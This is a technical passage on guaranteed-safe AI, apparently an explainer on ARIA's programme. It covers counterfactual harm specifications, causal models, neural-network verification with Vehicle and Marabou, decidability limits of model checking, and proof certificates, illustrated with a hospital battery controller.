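ARIA's first thesis contains a specification that compares two runs in a more demanding way. Dalrymple gives it as an example of an upper bound on harm from an AI controller:

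E ω∼Ω [ ∃v ∈ V: Harmed(v)(WorldModel(AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴.

V is the set of people, and ω fixes the outcome of everything the model leaves to chance. The expectation is the probability that the AI controller harms at least one person who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Both runs use the same ω, so the formula compares the same power cut with and without the controller's actions.

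For the battery, ω is a list of hourly results. Suppose that an empty battery harms everyone on a ventilator. If the controller charges the ambulance in the first hour, the battery empties after the supply fails to return three times in a row. If it does nothing, the battery empties after four failures. The outcomes differ only when three failures are followed by a return, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, far above the limit. The formula counts only harm that doing nothing would have avoided, so a controller that never charges the ambulance has a probability of 0 and passes, even though the battery still empties in 6.25% of cuts.

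### Why distributions are not enough

Suppose the hospital has two spare lines to the grid, and each fails in 1% of power cuts. By default the hospital uses line 1, but the AI controller switches to line 2. Patients come to harm if the line in use fails. The probability of harm is then 0.01 with or without the controller, but the counterfactual probability depends on how the failures are related:

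| When the lines fail | Harm under the controller | Harm if it does nothing | Harm only under the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| always in the same cuts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| independently | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| never in the same cut | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Only the first row meets the limit of 10⁻⁴. In general, if harm has probability a under the controller and b otherwise, the last column can take any value from max(0, a − b) to min(a, 1 − b).

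Engineers could find out which row is right by inspecting both lines after every cut. A similar check is impossible for a drug, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without it.

This is a problem for the formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which a specification depends only on the policy and the world model's distributions. If the states record only whether the line in use failed, all three rows have the same world model, so no such specification can give the right answer for all three. The definition is too narrow for the counterfactual queries that the same paper proposes including in specifications.

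### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* supplies the missing information. Its *exogenous* variables get their values from outside the model, according to a given joint probability distribution. Each *endogenous* variable has an equation that computes it from other variables, and no variable may depend on itself, directly or through other variables. An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation, for example with a constant, and leaves the others unchanged. To answer a counterfactual query, we draw the exogenous values once and solve the equations twice, once under each intervention.

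For the spare lines, let u be a random whole number from 1 to 100, and let line 1 fail if u = 1. In one model, line 2 also fails if u = 1, and in another, it fails if u = 2. In both models each line fails with probability 0.01, but the counterfactual probability is 0 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

A probabilistic program is close to a structural causal model, since a trace fixes all its random choices. But the two runs compared in a counterfactual query must use the same random result for the same event. Suppose the program makes one extra `flip` when the ambulance charges, to decide whether the charger trips a fuse. Every later choice in that run then takes the next random result in the sequence, so the two runs no longer describe the same power cut. Naming each random choice would prevent this, much as names distinguish Knightian choices. A compiler that preserves only the program's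 distribution could also change the answer to the query. Dalrymple expects that modellers can write predicates such as `Harmed` in the modelling language, but that counterfactual queries and probability bounds will need an extended language for specifications.

The main objection to such a specification is that the right equations may never be identifiable from data. A verifier could then assume the worst case, min(a, 1 − b). A controller passes this test if the total probability of harm under it is below 10⁻⁴. But in a hospital where 1% of patients would come to harm regardless of the controller, even a controller that causes no harm would fail.

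The choice of baseline matters too. If staff leave the ambulance plugged in and "do nothing" means that it keeps charging, the battery empties in the third hour with probability 0.25. A controller that unplugs the ambulance after one hour reduces this probability to 0.125 and never causes harm that the baseline would have avoided, so it passes the counterfactual test. But 0.125 still exceeds the original limit of 0.1, so the hospital needs both specifications.

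Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a different definition of harm, based on work by Beckers and others, that doesn't use doing nothing as the baseline. The causal model gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and sets a default utility that counts as normal. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. If the supply fails to return exactly three times, the extra hour of charging now counts as harm, because unplugging the ambulance at once would have saved the battery. But someone has to choose the utilities and the default, and Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

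Dalrymple's formula also becomes stricter as the number of people grows. If a controller serves 1,000 patients and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of counterfactual harm, the probability that at least one is harmed is about 0.001, ten times the limit. Lives the controller saves do not offset this risk in the formula.

### Learned predicates

It may be impossible to specify by hand which patient states count as distress. A neural network trained on examples could label those states instead, and a temporal formula could use the label like any other predicate. Formulas with such learned predicates are at level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications, which runs from 0 to 7. Level 5 requires people to have audited every part.

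A proof that uses a learned predicate applies only to what the network classifies as distress. If the network misses one case in five, a proved limit of 0.0625 on detected cases corresponds to about 0.078 for actual cases. Even this correction may be too small, because a controller that optimises hard could steer towards states in which the network makes mistakes. The example that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, a 2019 system by Mao and others, learned visual concepts to answer questions about pictures, which is a very different task from proving safety.

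They also suggest avoiding the problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. For example, engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

### Vehicle

Vehicle is a language for requirements on a neural network that forms part of a larger system. According to *Vehicle* (2024), its compiler translates one specification into a loss function for training, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and code for the theorem prover Agda. For the battery controller from the section on hybrid systems, the requirement could be

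forall c t . (0 ≤ t ≤ 3 and 8 ≤ c + 2t < 8.5) ⇒ network(c, t) ≤ 0,

where a positive output means "charge the ambulance".

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, extend Vehicle to three more theorem provers: Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They divide a safety proof into two parts:

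ψ(N) and ∀f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

N is the network, S is the software around it, and W is the world model. Φ is the safety requirement for the whole system, and ψ is the requirement on the network. Marabou proves that N satisfies ψ, and a person uses a theorem prover to prove that if N satisfies ψ, then N and S together satisfy Φ in W. Teuber and colleagues divided their aircraft proofs in the same way but joined the two parts on paper. With Vehicle, both proofs take ψ from the same file.

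One example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The car never leaves the road if the network satisfies

|N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

for every current reading x₀ and previous reading x₁ between −3.25 and 3.25. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in all four theorem provers, for drives of any length.

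Their larger example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Here ψ requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stay within the safe level. Marabou verified this for the network, and a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines extends the result to any number of doses. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof of its kind for a continuous system in a general-purpose theorem prover. However, the world model is simple, treating the body as a single compartment and assuming that the concentration has stopped rising before the next dose is due.

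The theorem provers accept Marabou's result as an assumption, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof. The 2024 version of Vehicle also rejects non-linear constraints and formulas that alternate "for every" with "there exists". Vehicle has no operators for time or probability, so these have to go into W and Φ. A separate standard, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), defines a common language for queries to network verifiers. It formalises the language's syntax and semantics in Agda, which rules out ambiguities that are hard to notice in a standard written in prose.

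### A logic for training

A network trained only on data often violates its specification, so engineers would like to train it on the specification as well. Training reduces a numerical loss in small steps, so a true-or-false formula must first be translated into a number. If lower numbers are better and 0 or less means "satisfied", the obvious translation of "and" is the maximum of the two requirements' numbers, but this depends only on the worse requirement, so the other has no effect on training.

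Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, develop a logic whose proofs themselves have numerical values. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use it for training, with a smooth version of "and":

a and b = (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)).

This approaches the maximum as p grows. Suppose a network misses one requirement by 0.5 and another by 0.2. With p = 5, the loss is about 0.54, and its gradient gives the first requirement a weight of 82% and the second 18%. The drawback is that "a and a" exceeds a by (log 2)/p instead of equalling it. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable.

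The smooth version of "or" understates the loss, so it can hide the failure of both alternatives. If both miss by 0.1, for example, the loss for "one or the other" is about −0.04, and a negative loss looks like success. The trained network therefore still needs a separate verifier.

Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with several such logics and then checked them with Marabou through Vehicle. One test required that a slight change to an image of a handwritten digit not change its classification. Marabou verified this for 46% of the sampled images after training with the new logic, 10.4% after training with an older one called DL2, and none after training with the others. Results varied widely between training runs, and on a simpler property the new logic only tied with one based on STL.

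Another test, on pictures of clothes, shows that checking a network with attacks can be misleading. The network must not confuse clothing with footwear. After training with DL2, a standard attack found no violation for 99.8% of the images, but Marabou verified only 31% of the sample it was given. It left 36.6% undecided after 30 seconds each and found violations for the rest. After training with the new logic, Marabou verified 87.2% according to the detailed results, though the paper's introduction gives 97.4%. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative.

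Capucci and colleagues prove an exact relation between the loss and the degree to which a network satisfies its specification, but only for formulas without quantifiers, such as "for every input". ARIA's page for Dalrymple's programme lists the underlying project, led by Komendantskaya and Atkey, as "Quantitative Predicate Logic", and a predicate logic needs quantifiers. For now, the training procedure handles "for every nearby image" outside the logic by searching for the worst image it can find.

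### Specifications for composed systems

When engineers join two models, they also need a specification for the result. Libkind and Myers planned to extend DOTS with theories in which every system carries a certificate, and the assume-guarantee rules described earlier are a first instance. Siqueira (2026), in *Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines*, approaches the problem from logic, for systems that share variables. Joining two systems puts "and" between their formulas, and hiding a shared variable puts "there exists" in front. For the battery and the wards' equipment, with w for the power in watts, this gives

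∃V ∃A: V = 54 − 0.1A ∧ V = 1.25A ∧ w = V × A.

The formula is true only when w = 2,000, so other teams can use this power figure without knowing the voltage or current. Siqueira's construction also covers joined systems that become parts of larger systems.

This logic, *regular logic*, has "and" and "there exists" but lacks "not", "or" and "for all", so it can't build G ¬empty from the label `empty`. Nachmany's August 2026 talk *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* listed stronger logics as a next step, along with worked examples of certificates for Moore machines. Neither approach yet covers a probability limit such as P≤0.1 [F empty].

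## What can be decided automatically, and what cannot

Levesque and Brachman's tradeoff between expressiveness and reasoning suggests an argument against guaranteed-safe AI:

1. A model of a real system needs an expressive language.
2. No algorithm can answer every safety question in an expressive language.
3. A safety guarantee needs a proof.
4. So the more a language can describe, the less anyone can guarantee in it.

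The first premise is true of the language as a whole. In a 2024 call, Dalrymple asks for one that can describe power lines, radio beams, the movement of goods, epidemics, office delays and neural networks, and that prioritizes short descriptions over efficient computation. But no single model needs all of this, and the model of the hospital battery needs only a charge, a switch and a probability.

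The second premise is about *decidability*. A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every question in it correctly in finite time. If a class is undecidable, every algorithm gives a wrong answer or runs forever on some of its questions, though many others may still be easy.

The third premise requires a proof about one system, which the first two don't rule out. Together, the premises support only a weaker conclusion: an automatic verifier for an expressive language will sometimes fail. How often it fails depends on the language and on the models people write in it. These are the worst-case results for the main kinds of model:

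| Model and question | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Finite Markov chain or decision process, PCTL formula | polynomial time |
| Neural network with ReLU neurons, one range of inputs | NP-complete |
| Timed automaton, reachability | PSPACE-complete |
| Polynomial inequalities over the real numbers | decidable, in doubly exponential time |
| Petri net, reachability | decidable, but slower than any fixed tower of exponentials |
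| Partially observable decision process, best achievable probability | undecidable |
| Hybrid automaton, reachability | undecidable |
| Universal probabilistic program, termination with probability 1 | undecidable, and harder than the halting problem |

All known algorithms for NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, though PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory. The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936.

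### Finite models

A program checks a PCTL formula on a finite Markov chain by solving linear equations. Let p₁₀ be the probability that the battery eventually empties if it now holds 10 kWh and the supply is off, and define p₈, p₆, p₄ and p₂ in the same way. For the original battery, the equations are p₂ = 1, p₄ = p₂/2, p₆ = p₄/2 and so on, and we solved them by working backwards.

That no longer works if the charge can also rise. Suppose the hospital installs solar panels. In each hour of a cut they supply 4 kW with probability 1/2, which raises the charge by 2 kWh unless the battery is full, and otherwise they supply nothing. The equations are now

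p₂ = 1/2 + p₄/4
p₄ = p₂/4 + p₆/4
p₆ = p₄/4 + p₈/4
p₈ = p₆/4 + p₁₀/4
p₁₀ = p₈/4 + p₁₀/4.

Each 1/4 is the probability of one kind of weather times the probability that the supply stays off. The solution has p₁₀ = 2/571, about 0.0035. For a chain with n states, the standard elimination method takes about n³ steps.

If a controller makes choices, each equation takes the largest value over the available actions. Linear programming can solve these equations in polynomial time too. Most tools instead improve an estimate step by step, although Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) note in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms* that such methods generally need exponential time in the worst case.

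Longer formulas take more computation to check. To find the probability that the ambulance charges and the battery later empties, the checker adds a tracker to the model that records whether the ambulance has not yet charged, has charged, or has charged and then run out of battery. The combined model has up to three times as many states. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), the computation needed to check such formulas can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but only polynomially with the size of the model. Since most specifications are short, the size of the model is usually the greater problem.

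### Clocks, real numbers and tokens

A *timed automaton* is a hybrid automaton whose only continuous variables are clocks, which all run at the same rate. It has infinitely many states, but we can merge them into finitely many groups. Suppose the model compares its clocks only with whole numbers of hours. If one clock shows 0.3 and another 1.6, the second will reach a whole number first. The same is true at 0.4 and 1.9, so the automaton behaves alike in both states and we can put them in the same group. At 0.7 and 1.6 the first clock will reach a whole number first, so this state belongs to a different group. The merged model is bisimilar to the original, and *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) explains that a finite bisimilar model guarantees decidability. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

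Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every question about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, including ones with "for all" and "there exists". KeYmaera X relies on this for the last step of its proofs. The running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, which is why Jeannin and colleagues had to simplify their aircraft conditions by hand. Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable, because sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number, and no algorithm can settle every question about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

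Petri nets can also have infinitely many states, because a place can hold any number of tokens. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that reachability is decidable for them. In 2021, two groups proved that the worst-case time grows like the Ackermann function, whose value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits. Checking whether a place can ever hold *at least* a given number of tokens is easier, and it is enough for many safety questions, such as whether more than 20 patients could need ventilators at once.

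A transition in a Petri net can require a place to contain tokens, but it can't require the place to be empty. Adding that ability makes reachability undecidable, because two places that can be tested for emptiness can serve as the counters of a machine that can run any computer program.

### Neural networks and hidden states

A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which neurons have positive inputs, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But a network with 270 neurons, like those proposed for ACAS X, has 2^270 (about 1.9 × 10^81) possible patterns of positive and non-positive inputs. Verifiers avoid checking each one by ruling out large groups at once.

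These results concern a single decision by the network. If the network controls a system for unlimited time, its outputs affect its later inputs, and such a loop can in principle simulate any computer. Teuber and colleagues avoid this problem by using a control envelope, so they have to check only one decision at a time.

In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the controller sees only some features of the state. It may therefore need to remember everything it has observed, and no algorithm can always find the highest probability of success over all such controllers. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) apply the model checker Storm to a children's game in which players must collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model has 22,469 states, but the players can distinguish only 546 situations. In one version, someone secretly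 removes fruit before the game starts. Storm computes lower and upper bounds on the players' best chance of winning, and both are 0.65986. With full information, the chance would be 0.66574.

The undecidable question is about all possible controllers, but a verifier usually receives one finished controller. If that controller has finite memory, it and the model together form an ordinary finite Markov chain. A safety proof can also assume that an opponent sees everything, which gives a valid upper bound that may be too high, as 0.66574 is here.

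### How a hybrid automaton can simulate a computer

In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998; first published in 1995) prove that reachability is undecidable even for a timed automaton with one extra variable that can change at two different rates. They show how such an automaton can simulate a *two-counter machine*, a simple computer whose finite program can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, and test whether a counter is zero. Two-counter machines can run any computer program, given a suitable encoding, so their halting problem is undecidable.

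The automaton stores a counter in a clock c. The counter values 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to c = 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and each further increment halves c. The automaton works in rounds of 4 time units and normally resets c to 0 whenever c reaches 4, so c has the same value at the end of a round as at the start.

To subtract 1 from the counter, the automaton has to double c. It uses the variable z, which can rise at rate 1 or 2. Suppose the counter is at 2, so that c = 1/2:

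1. In the first round, c reaches 4 after 3.5 time units. The automaton resets c and z to 0 and lets z rise at rate 2. When the round ends half a unit later, c is 1/2 and z is 1.
2. In the second round, z rises at rate 1 and reaches 4 after 3 time units. At that moment the automaton resets c to 0. When the round ends one unit later, c is 1, so the counter is at 1.

Using the two rates in the opposite order halves c, which adds 1 to the counter. The counter is zero if c = 2 at the start of a round. A second clock stores the other counter. The automaton can reach its "halted" state if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm for reachability would solve the halting problem.

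Henzinger and colleagues prove this for any two different rates, including −2 and −4, the rates at which the hospital's charge falls. But the construction needs infinite precision. When a counter reaches 100, c is 2^(−99), which no physical clock could distinguish from zero.

They also give two conditions that make reachability decidable again. The model must not compare variables that change at different rates, and a variable must receive a new value, unrelated to its old one, whenever its rate changes. The rates may be uncertain, so the wards could draw anything between 1.8 and 2.2 kW. The battery violates the second condition because plugging in the ambulance changes the rate but not the charge. Miller describes a larger decidable class in *Decidability and Complexity Results for Timed Automata and Semi-linear Hybrid Automata*.

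### Why complete proof rules don't give a decision procedure

Undecidability limits proofs as well as algorithms. If one of these automata can reach a harmful state, a program can eventually discover this by following all runs further and further. If every safe automaton also had a proof of safety in some fixed, sound proof system, we could search for a harmful run and a proof at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed. This would give us a procedure for deciding whether any of these automata is safe, which is impossible. So in any sound proof system, some safe automata have no proof of safety.

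Platzer's theorem that differential dynamic logic is *relatively* complete doesn't contradict this, because it assumes we can settle every question about differential equations alone. He showed that every formula of the logic is equivalent to one about differential equations, without loops or switches.

No algorithm can settle all those questions. With s = 0 and r = 1 at the start, the equations s′ = r and r′ = −s make s the sine of the elapsed time, which is zero at whole-number multiples of π. Differential equations can therefore pick out the whole numbers, and Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent proof system with checkable proofs can establish every truth about whole-number arithmetic. Platzer's theorem does mean that when a proof fails, the engineer needs another fact about differential equations, often an invariant, and adding more rules for loops or switches would not help.

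### Probabilistic programs

Even in a restricted language such as Dice, finding a program's exact distribution can take too long. Suppose a short program flips a fair coin for each of 100 true-or-false variables and returns whether a given logical formula is true. The probability of "true", multiplied by 2^100, is the number of ways to satisfy the formula. Counting them is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

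Unlimited loops make analysis harder still. An ordinary program halts if it stops after some finite number of steps. A probabilistic program terminates with probability 1 if, *for every* ε above 0, there is some number of steps within which it stops with probability at least 1 − ε. Kaminski and Katoen (2014), in *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard*, prove that deciding whether a probabilistic program terminates with probability 1 is exactly as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every input. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide this. Deciding whether a program's expected result equals a given number is equally hard.

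A safety proof needs only an upper bound on the probability of harm, but Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja (2019), in *On the Hardness of Analyzing Probabilistic Programs*, prove that upper bounds on expected values are harder to establish than lower ones. To establish a lower bound on the probability of harm, we can follow more and more runs until the total probability of the harmful ones exceeds the bound. For an upper bound, we also have to rule out harm in the runs that haven't finished. Suppose a program performs a long computation and empties the battery if the computation finishes. To show that the probability of an empty battery is at most 0.1, we must prove that the computation runs forever.

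This difficulty disappears if we know that a program terminates with probability 1. As Diabolo follows the loop for longer, the probability of unfinished runs shrinks towards zero, and the bounds it computes get as close together as we like. A proof of termination is therefore useful even when the specification doesn't mention termination.

Conditioning has its own undecidability result. In *Noncomputable Conditional Distributions*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2011) construct a program that picks a number n with probability 2^(−n). It then prints the binary digits of a random number x while running the nth computer program, one step per digit. If that program halts, the next digit is 0 with probability 2/3. Every other digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

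A computer can print as many of these digits as we want. Suppose we observe x exactly and ask which n the program picked. The observation multiplies the weight of n by 4/3 or 2/3 if the nth program halts, and leaves it unchanged if that program never halts. An algorithm that computed the posterior would therefore solve the halting problem. Ackerman, Freer and Roy also prove that conditioning becomes computable if the observation includes independent random noise of a suitable kind. Real measurements are noisy, so the uncomputability result is unlikely to matter to an engineer who conditions on a voltage reading.

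### State explosion

A finite model can be far too large to check in practice, even when the checking problem is decidable. Suppose the hospital has 20 batteries, each with six charge levels from 0 to 10 kWh. Together they have 6^20 joint states, about 3.7 × 10^15, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 29 petabytes. The time to check the model is polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of batteries.

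The model may not need all these states. If the batteries are interchangeable, we can record only how many are at each level, which leaves 53,130 states. If they always drain together, only six states are reachable. Neither shortcut works if each battery serves a different ward and has its own chance of failing.

PRISM's developers expect its default method to handle 10^7 to 10^8 states on an ordinary PC. Another of its methods has handled 10^10 or 10^11 in some case studies, but the 20 batteries have more than 30,000 times as many states as that. That method stores the model as a decision diagram, in which repeated parts appear only once. Storm's diagram for the fruit game represents almost 45,000 transitions with 946 nodes. According to the *Computation engines* page of PRISM's manual, decision diagrams often perform badly when a model has many distinct probabilities. Storm can also merge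 bisimilar states, which removes 95% of the fruit game's states.

Questions that don't involve probabilities can be decided for larger systems. Kwiatkowska's older paper *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM* mentions systems with more than 10^30 states for such questions, compared with 10^10 for questions that need numerical computation.

More realistic timing also makes models larger. In a continuous-time Markov chain, every delay has an exponential distribution, so a single delay can't represent a generator that always starts after exactly ten minutes. PRISM's developers suggest replacing the delay with a series of short random ones. With 1,000 stages, the total is typically within about 20 seconds of ten minutes, but the model becomes about 1,000 times larger.

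### Keeping the models separate

*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that analyses several models separately and passes numbers between them, to avoid building one huge model. The framework comes from the ARIA-funded ULTIMATE project at the University of York. In one case study, a robot helps people put on a coat. A continuous-time model gives the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds, and a partially observable model of the dressing process uses this probability. Across five case studies, each sample property took between 0.03 and 3.1 seconds to check on a laptop.

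Two models may also depend on each other. The robot's controller adjusts the component that monitors the user according to that component's accuracy, and the adjustment changes the accuracy. ULTIMATE turns such loops into equations and solves them. In a case study of a currency trading system, it had to search for the solution by numerical optimisation. The result is an estimate, so a safety proof would need a separate bound on its error.

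A single probability passed between models also leaves out correlation. Suppose two wards have separate batteries, and each battery model receives only the probability of 0.0625 that a cut lasts longer than four hours. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.004 for both batteries emptying, but the correct value is 0.0625, because the same cut affects both wards. Parts that share a random event have to stay in the same model, or the modeller has to use a bound that holds for any correlation.

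### Worst cases and restricted languages

A worst-case result covers a whole class of models and is a poor guide to any particular one. The model of the 20 batteries belongs to the easiest class in the table but is too large to check directly. The fruit game with hidden information belongs to an undecidable class, yet Storm bounds the answer to five decimal places. Mitra tells students in *Reachability analysis* that safety cannot be verified automatically for a class of hybrid automata. The proof uses automata that were designed to be hard, and their behavior can depend on details as fine as the 99th binary digit of a clock, which a hospital's controller does not need.

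*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists running out of time or memory as a third possible outcome of a check, besides "yes" and "no". If the hospital treats this outcome as a refusal, undecidability can lead a sound verifier to reject safe controllers, but not to approve unsafe ones. These rejections matter because a hospital that can't get any useful controller approved may be tempted to use one without a proof.

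Engineers can often avoid this by translating a difficult model into a restricted language, as long as the translation is a sound abstraction:

- For the leaking battery, the earlier bound of 2.1 kWh an hour on the fall in charge can replace the differential equation.
- If the controller decides every quarter of an hour whether to charge the ambulance, there are 65,536 possible plans for a four-hour cut. The final charge depends only on how many quarter-hours the ambulance charges, so there are 17 cases to check. The proof covers only four hours.
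- Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed in 2012 that many undecidable questions over bounded ranges become decidable if we accept a small margin of error. For example, an algorithm could either prove that the charge stays above 2 kWh, or report that it might fall below 2.1 kWh if the model is slightly wrong.

Researchers are still extending automatic methods to richer models. Effective analysis of systems whose repair times can follow any distribution used to rely on simulation. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026), in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)*, replace simulation with model checking on an interval abstraction.

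A shared language could therefore be expressive overall and still have a restricted part, with a way to identify the models that fall within it and prove their properties automatically. For any other model, a person or an AI system has to search for a proof specific to that model, and a simple program could check the result if it came with a certificate.

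## Certificates that are hard to find and easy to check

No algorithm can find a proof for every safe system in an expressive language, but a proof may still be easy to check once found. A verifier can therefore use a powerful program that nobody has to trust to search for evidence, called a proof certificate, and a small trusted program to check it. The search can use guesswork, a neural network or a team of AI agents. Its mistakes waste time but can't get a false claim accepted, as long as the checker is correct.

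### A certificate for the battery

Let V assign a number to each state of the power cut. If the supply is still off at the start of hour k, V(k) = 0.5^(5−k). Once the supply has returned, V = 0.

| State | V | Average of V one hour later |
|---|---|---|
| hour 1, supply off | 0.0625 | 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 |
| hour 2, supply off | 0.125 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| hour 3, supply off | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
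| hour 4, supply off | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| hour 5, supply off | 1 | – |

The checker confirms that V is never negative, that it never rises on average before hour five, and that it equals 1 in hour five, when the battery is certain to empty. Let p be the probability that the cut reaches hour five. The average of V at the end is then at least p. That average started at V(1) and never rose, so p is at most V(1) = 0.0625.

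A quantity whose average never rises is a *supermartingale*. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, state the general rule for a region I of the state space. If V is never negative, never rises on average inside I and is at least 1 everywhere outside I, then

P(the system ever leaves I) ≤ V(starting state).

The exponential bound for the battery with random noise was a certificate of this kind too.

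If the hourly probability r that the supply returns is only known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case probabilities from the interval model form a certificate, V(k) = 0.6^(5−k). Its average an hour later is (1 − r) × 0.6^(4−k), which is at most V(k) because 1 − r is at most 0.6. The bound is again V(1) = 0.1296.

A certificate doesn't have to be exact. The numbers 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 also pass, and they prove a bound of 0.1, which is all the specification requires. If a faulty search produced 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, the checker would reject them at hour four, where the average rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

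Rough numbers can also replace an exact solution. For the battery with solar panels, we solved five equations to get a probability of 2/571. We can instead set V to 1 for an empty battery and to 0.6, 0.2, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01 for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 kWh. With 4 kWh, for example, the average value of V an hour later is 0.6/4 + 0.06/4 = 0.165, which is below the current value of 0.2. The average is also below the current value at the other levels, so a full battery empties with probability at most 0.01, however long the cut lasts.

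### Certificates without probabilities

A *barrier function* certifies that a system never reaches a forbidden state. The function is at most 0 at the start and positive in every forbidden state, and it never rises as the system runs. For example, B = 10 − 2.1t − c expresses the earlier bound for the leaking battery. The charge can't fall below 1.6 kWh in the first four hours, because B would then be positive.

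For the heated rooms, x² + y² served as a Lyapunov function, but other systems need a less obvious one to show that they settle at their target. Suppose the hospital's generator has just started and its voltage swings around the right value. Let x be the error and y its rate of change, with x′ = y and y′ = −x − y. We can't use x² as the measure of distance, because the error grows again with each swing. But V = 3x² + 2xy + 2y² works, since its rate of change is

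6xy + 2y² + 2x(−x − y) + 4y(−x − y) = −2x² − 2y².

V therefore falls until x and y are both zero. The coefficients 3, 2 and 2 take some work to find but only one line of algebra to check.

We also need V to be positive everywhere else. It is, because it equals 2x² + (x + y)² + y², and squares are never negative. A sum of squares is therefore a certificate for a polynomial inequality. *Positivstellensatz* certificates extend the idea to inequalities that hold only in a given region. Dalrymple included them in his 2024 list of the kinds of certificate that ARIA's language might support.

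The same list includes proofs from automatic solvers, which establish a claim by showing that it has no counterexample. Suppose the claim is that c ≥ 2 whenever c + 2t = 10 and t ≤ 4. A counterexample would have c < 2. Adding this to 2t ≤ 8 gives c + 2t < 10, which contradicts c + 2t = 10. The solver's proof records which inequalities to combine and how, so the checker only has to do the arithmetic. Alethe and LFSC are two formats for such proofs.

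*Bound propagation* certifies a range for a neural network's output. Let x be the number of kWh by which the charge exceeds 5, and suppose a tiny network computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5,

where a positive output means "charge the ambulance". We want to prove that it never charges when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so the total is at most 0.5. That bound is correct but too high to prove the claim, because the two neurons are never active together.

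A *branch-and-bound* search splits the range and computes a bound for each part. If x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the total is at most −0.5. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the same bound holds. The certificate is the tree of splits, with a bound for each branch. The checker recomputes the bounds and confirms that the branches cover the whole range.

### Temporal logic with probabilities

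To certify that an event eventually happens, we need a function that is never negative and that falls by at least a fixed amount on average at every step until the event. For the return of the supply, we can use a function that is 1 while the supply is off and 0 afterwards. If r is at least 0.4, this function falls by at least 0.4 on average in each hour of the cut. It can't keep doing so forever without becoming negative, so the supply returns with probability 1.

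Abate and colleagues combine the two ideas to bound the probability of any formula in linear temporal logic. One function bounds the probability of leaving a region, and others show that the formula is true with probability 1 if the system stays inside. Their example is a gambler who wins 1 with probability 0.51 and loses 1 with probability 0.49. With m for his money, the formula is

(m ≥ 10) U G(m ≥ 100),

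which means that his money eventually stays at 100 or more for good, and never falls below 10 before that.

The first function is (49/51)^(m−9). Its average doesn't change from one bet to the next, because 0.51 × 49/51 + 0.49 × 51/49 = 1. It equals 1 when he has 9 left, so if he starts with 50, he falls below 10 with probability at most (49/51)^41, or about 0.194. A second function shows that if he never falls below 10, his money eventually stays above 100 with probability 1. The formula is therefore true with probability at least 0.80. A similar certificate for the negated formula gives an upper bound of 0.81.

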